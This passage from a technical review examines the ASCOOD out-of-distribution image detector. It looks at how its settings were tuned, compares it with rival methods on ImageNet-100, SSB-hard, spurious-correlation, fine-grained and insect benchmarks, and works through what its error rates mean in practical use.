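| CIFAR-10 | Random shuffling | SCALE |
| CIFAR-100 | Invariant shuffling | SCALE |
| ImageNet-100 | Gradient addition, α = 10 | Energy |

The weight λ of the uncertainty loss also varies. A user with a new dataset would have to make all these choices again, and a poor choice can noticeably worsen detection. If ASCOOD had used gradient addition on CelebA as well, its lead over CIDER would have been smaller than the spread in CIDER's results.

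Regmi tunes the scores on validation sets of OOD images, choosing the settings with the highest AUROC, and selects the trained network by its accuracy on known classes. The experiments largely follow the OpenOOD benchmark, where tuning on outliers is standard. But for ODIN on the spurious datasets, Regmi searched seven perturbation sizes, from 0.0014 to 0.0098, while OpenOOD specifies only the two smallest.

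ASCOOD therefore trains without external data, as claimed, but the full procedure behind the published figures does use such data. The supplement does not explain how the validation outliers for the spurious datasets relate to the test outliers. It is also unclear whether the validation images determined the choice of edit and score, or whether the test results influenced those choices. If the test results did, the figures would somewhat overstate performance. This matters most on Aircraft, where the lead over GEN is about half the spread between runs. Such selection could not plausibly explain the 20-point lead on Waterbirds.

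A test that fixed one edit, one score and one rule for setting α in advance, then applied them to all seven datasets, would give a new user a fairer estimate. The published results do not include such a test. The MSP results come closest, because they at least hold the score constant.

### ImageNet-100 and SSB-hard

ASCOOD looks weaker on the larger datasets once all the rivals are included. The main text of *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* compares 14 methods for conventional OOD detection on ImageNet-100, where ASCOOD's average FPR95 of 23.12% is almost 8 points lower than that of the next best, CIDER. A longer table in the supplement includes NPOS, which has a lower FPR95 of 16.84%. The shorter table omits NPOS, although the main comparison on the other datasets includes it.

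The most relevant rows from the supplement are below, with FPR95 and AUROC in percent. FDBD is a post-hoc score based on how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes.

| Method | Conventional OOD | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.24 / 88.80 | 58.33 / 80.94 |
| RMDS | 31.28 / 88.04 | 57.64 / 83.65 |
| FDBD | 25.41 / 93.96 | 58.87 / 81.95 |
| NPOS | 16.84 / 95.93 | 58.80 / 80.18 |
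| Dream-OOD | 35.96 / 90.35 | 55.67 / 83.30 |
| ASCOOD, energy loss | 24.99 / 93.54 | 56.09 / 83.91 |
| ASCOOD, KL loss | 23.12 / 94.02 | 57.93 / 81.66 |

NPOS's lead over ASCOOD comes mostly from textures, where its FPR95 is 11.80% against ASCOOD's 25.20%. ASCOOD is slightly ahead on OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. FDBD comes within about 2 points of ASCOOD without any retraining, and its AUROC is nearly the same. The supplement gives no spreads for these results, so differences of a point or two mean little.

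ASCOOD has the highest AUROC on SSB-hard, but only with the energy loss. With the KL loss, which produced the main results on conventional OOD, it falls behind RMDS, Dream-OOD and FDBD. RMDS, a post-hoc score, has the second-highest AUROC, although Dream-OOD is listed as second in the main text.

Every method in the supplement has a high FPR95 on SSB-hard, at least 55%. ASCOOD with the KL loss improves on MSP by only 0.4 points, and NPOS, the best method for conventional OOD detection, is no better than MSP here.

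Training on real outliers does not solve this problem either, as Wan and colleagues found with 200 ImageNet classes. Their own method, AOE, changes the target for each outlier from the uniform distribution to a softened copy of the classifier's current prediction:

q = softmax(z / T)

Here z is the outlier's logits and T is a temperature between 1 and 10, learned during training. A school bus can keep a slightly higher probability for "truck" than for "cat", a difference that the uniform target penalises. AOE lowered FPR95 on SSB-hard and NINCO only from 52.6% with ordinary outlier exposure to 50.5%, so about half the outliers still passed.

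Similar outliers are easier to detect when CIFAR-10 is the known data. ASCOOD with MSP has an average FPR95 of 26.2% on images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, compared with 48.2% for an ordinary classifier. RotPred, which trains the network to predict image rotations as well as classes, has 28.1%, and its spread overlaps with ASCOOD's. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* omits outlier exposure from this comparison because that method's training outliers came from Tiny ImageNet. Wan and colleagues trained outlier exposure on Tiny ImageNet classes that do not occur in the tests, and it reached 19.8% on the same two test sets. Suitable real outliers thus still work better than ASCOOD's artificial ones, at least on this benchmark.

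### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images sent to a classifier are OOD. At the usual threshold, the detector wrongly flags 45 of the 900 ID images (5%). It also accepts about 11 of the 100 OOD images at ASCOOD's error rate on Waterbirds, or about 41 at ASCOOD's error rate on Car.

In the Waterbirds case, the user has 134 flagged images to check, and 89 of them are OOD. Of the 866 accepted images, 1.3% are OOD, compared with 10% without a detector. In the Car case, 59 of the 104 flagged images and 4.6% of the accepted ones are OOD. An ordinary classifier with MSP would accept about 60 outliers at its Waterbirds rate and 58 at its Car rate.

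A flag is much less useful when outliers are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 images are OOD, the detector still flags about 50 ID images by mistake. It catches about 9 outliers at the Waterbirds rate and 6 at the Car rate, so between 85% and 90% of its flags are false alarms. FPR95 and AUROC would not change, because neither depends on the proportion of outliers.

These calculations use the usual definition of FPR95, which Wan and colleagues also give. Regmi describes the metric the other way round, but both papers report the same result for MSP on CIFAR-10 with similar outliers (48.17 ± 3.92%), so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong.

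If Regmi's description is correct, the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers, and FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector flags in the process. The same 1,000 images would then give very different numbers:

| Meaning of FPR95 | Dataset | ID images flagged (of 900) | Outliers accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers accepted when 95% of ID images pass | Waterbirds | 45 | 11 |
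| | Car | 45 | 41 |
| ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers | Waterbirds | 102 | 5 |
| | Car | 367 | 5 |

ODIN's odd results on Waterbirds fit the second reading better. With only two classes, the top softmax probability can be so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. If this happens for more than 5% of the empty scenes, any threshold that catches 95% of them also flags every ID image, because no score can exceed 1. FPR95 would then be 100% even with a respectable AUROC. Under the usual definition, FPR95 reaches 100% only if more than 5% of the birds score no higher than the lowest-scoring empty scene, which seems less likely.

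This ambiguity matters to someone deciding whether to use a detector. On Car, depending on the reading, the detector either misses 41 of 100 unfamiliar cars or needlessly flags 367 of 900 familiar ones for checking. The ambiguity does not affect AUROC, and comparisons between methods in the same table remain fair.

Both readings also assume that the images the detector is used on resemble the test images. The user normally sets the threshold on ID images from the original collection. If photographs of known classes from a new camera tend to score lower, the detector will flag more than 5% of them.

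### What the test images leave out

The spurious outliers in these tests are either scenery without a bird or faces of bald men. The Waterbirds tests contain no set of unfamiliar birds or other objects, such as hens or boats, against familiar backgrounds. A classifier that learned to reject pictures with nothing in the foreground could do very well on empty lakes but still accept a picture of a boat.

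Waterbirds and CelebA, the two spurious-correlation datasets, also have only two classes each, and a strong correlation hurts softmax scores most when there are two classes. Zohrabi and colleagues consider both datasets too limited in scale and realism for a full evaluation, and note that some of CelebA's labels are wrong. The two benchmarks also seem to measure different things, since the nearest-neighbour score that was almost perfect on Waterbirds in their tests failed on CelebA.

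They also tested their method, SPROD, and the nearest-neighbour score with fewer training images while keeping the spurious correlation the same. Both methods still worked well. On CelebA, both detected bald men better with a small training set than with the full one. More data would normally give a better picture of the known classes, so this result is a reason for caution about small differences on CelebA.

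Zohrabi and colleagues' Animals MetaCoCo benchmark is closer to ordinary use because its outliers have both a familiar background and a real foreground object. Regmi does not test ASCOOD on this benchmark or the other two they added, so its results on spurious OOD come from two datasets.

The fine-grained tests are more realistic because the unseen cars and aircraft are real classes from the same collections. Their weakness is that each dataset was tested with only one choice of unseen classes. On Aircraft, MSP has a lower FPR95 with this choice than with any of the three that Zhang and colleagues tried, so the ten unseen variants here may be relatively easy to detect, or the classifier may be better trained. On Car, ASCOOD's FPR95 of 40.8% is only 3 points below the 43.9% that Li, Huang and Guan reported for MSP with different choices of unseen models. Differences in set-up between laboratories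 can therefore change results by far more than ASCOOD's one-point lead over MixOE.

The networks for all four hard benchmarks were also pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds, cars and aircraft. Results may be worse on images that look nothing like those in ImageNet.

Regmi uses medical imaging to motivate ASCOOD, but none of the seven datasets is medical. VOS and GCOS mostly failed to detect unfamiliar eye diseases, but these are closer to fine-grained than spurious OOD, so those results don't test the detectors on imaging artefacts either.

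### Unknown insects

Insect monitoring is a more demanding test because field cameras regularly photograph species the classifier has never seen. Open-Insect is a 2025 benchmark for this task. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a related benchmark for discovering new species, reports that Open-Insect groups unseen species by geography and has a separate test set of species that are probably new to science.

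*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ASCOOD on the Central American part of Open-Insect. The unseen insects fall into three groups: local species, non-local species, and insects that are not moths. A further test uses images from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, which come from a different source. The table gives AUROC for the three groups, then FPR95 for the island and accuracy on the known species, all in percent.

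| Method | Local | Non-local | Non-moth | Island, FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCOOD | 83.3 ± 0.9 | 83.5 ± 1.1 | 85.5 ± 0.8 | 81.5 ± 3.6 | 91.5 |
| NECO | 79.5 ± 1.1 | 78.9 ± 1.4 | 95.5 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 3.4 | 93.7 |
| FDBD | 92.7 ± 0.5 | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 96.2 ± 0.2 | 25.2 ± 2.6 | 93.7 |
| MixOE | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 98.1 ± 0.3 | 98.1 ± 1.1 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 94.5 |
| CUBE | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 98.7 ± 0.1 | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 16.1 ± 1.2 | 94.9 |

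ASCOOD did worse than most other methods on local and non-local species. On insects other than moths, which should be the easiest group, it came last by 10 points. Its FPR95 on the island images was about twice that of the next worst method. At this rate, it would accept about 82 of every 100 images of unknown insects, while FDBD, which only adds a score to an ordinary classifier, would accept about 25.

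The island results are less one-sided on a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, where ASCOOD scored 11.1%, ahead of four post-hoc methods but well behind MixOE's 32.1%. ASCOOD may detect some of the unknown insects very clearly but confuse many others with known species.

This result conflicts sharply with ASCOOD's lead on Car and Aircraft, possibly because of the settings. Tan and colleagues, who were testing a rival method of their own, give training details for several methods but not for ASCOOD. They do not say how they made the outliers, which score they used or what values they gave α and λ. They also used a ConvNeXt-T instead of a ResNet. ASCOOD's accuracy on known species was 2.2 points lower than an ordinary classifier's, whereas Regmi found little loss or even a gain on every dataset. This suggests that the settings did not suit the task. If so, the result still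 shows how poorly ASCOOD can perform on new data when its settings are not well chosen.

MixOE and CUBE had an important advantage, since they trained on photographs of other insect species. CUBE uses these auxiliary species to learn a separate boundary around each known one. Besides its ordinary logit z_c, every known species c has an "exit" logit e_c, and the probability that an insect resembling c is actually unknown is

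π_c = exp(e_c) / (exp(z_c) + exp(e_c))

If z_c is 4, this probability is 12% when e_c is 2 and 88% when e_c is 6. Each auxiliary photograph trains the exits of the known species it most resembles. An unfamiliar moth can then fail the test for the one species it looks like, even if it is much more similar to the known moths than a beetle is.

Most of the improvement on local species came from using the auxiliary photographs. A version trained only on known species had an AUROC of 92.9%. Adding a simple penalty for assigning auxiliary insects to similar known species raised this to 94.9%, and the rest of CUBE added only 0.9 points. CUBE also uses a pre-trained model that matches pictures of organisms with their scientific names, and whose training data may have included some of the "unknown" species.

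Adding location data gave mixed results. CUBE-E, a version that also checks whether a predicted species is plausible where the photograph was taken, raised AUROC on non-local species from 98.7% to 99.7%, but it also raised FPR95 on the island images from 16.1% to 19.5%. An unknown species that lives alongside the known ones easily passes a location check, so the detector must still use the photograph to distinguish them.
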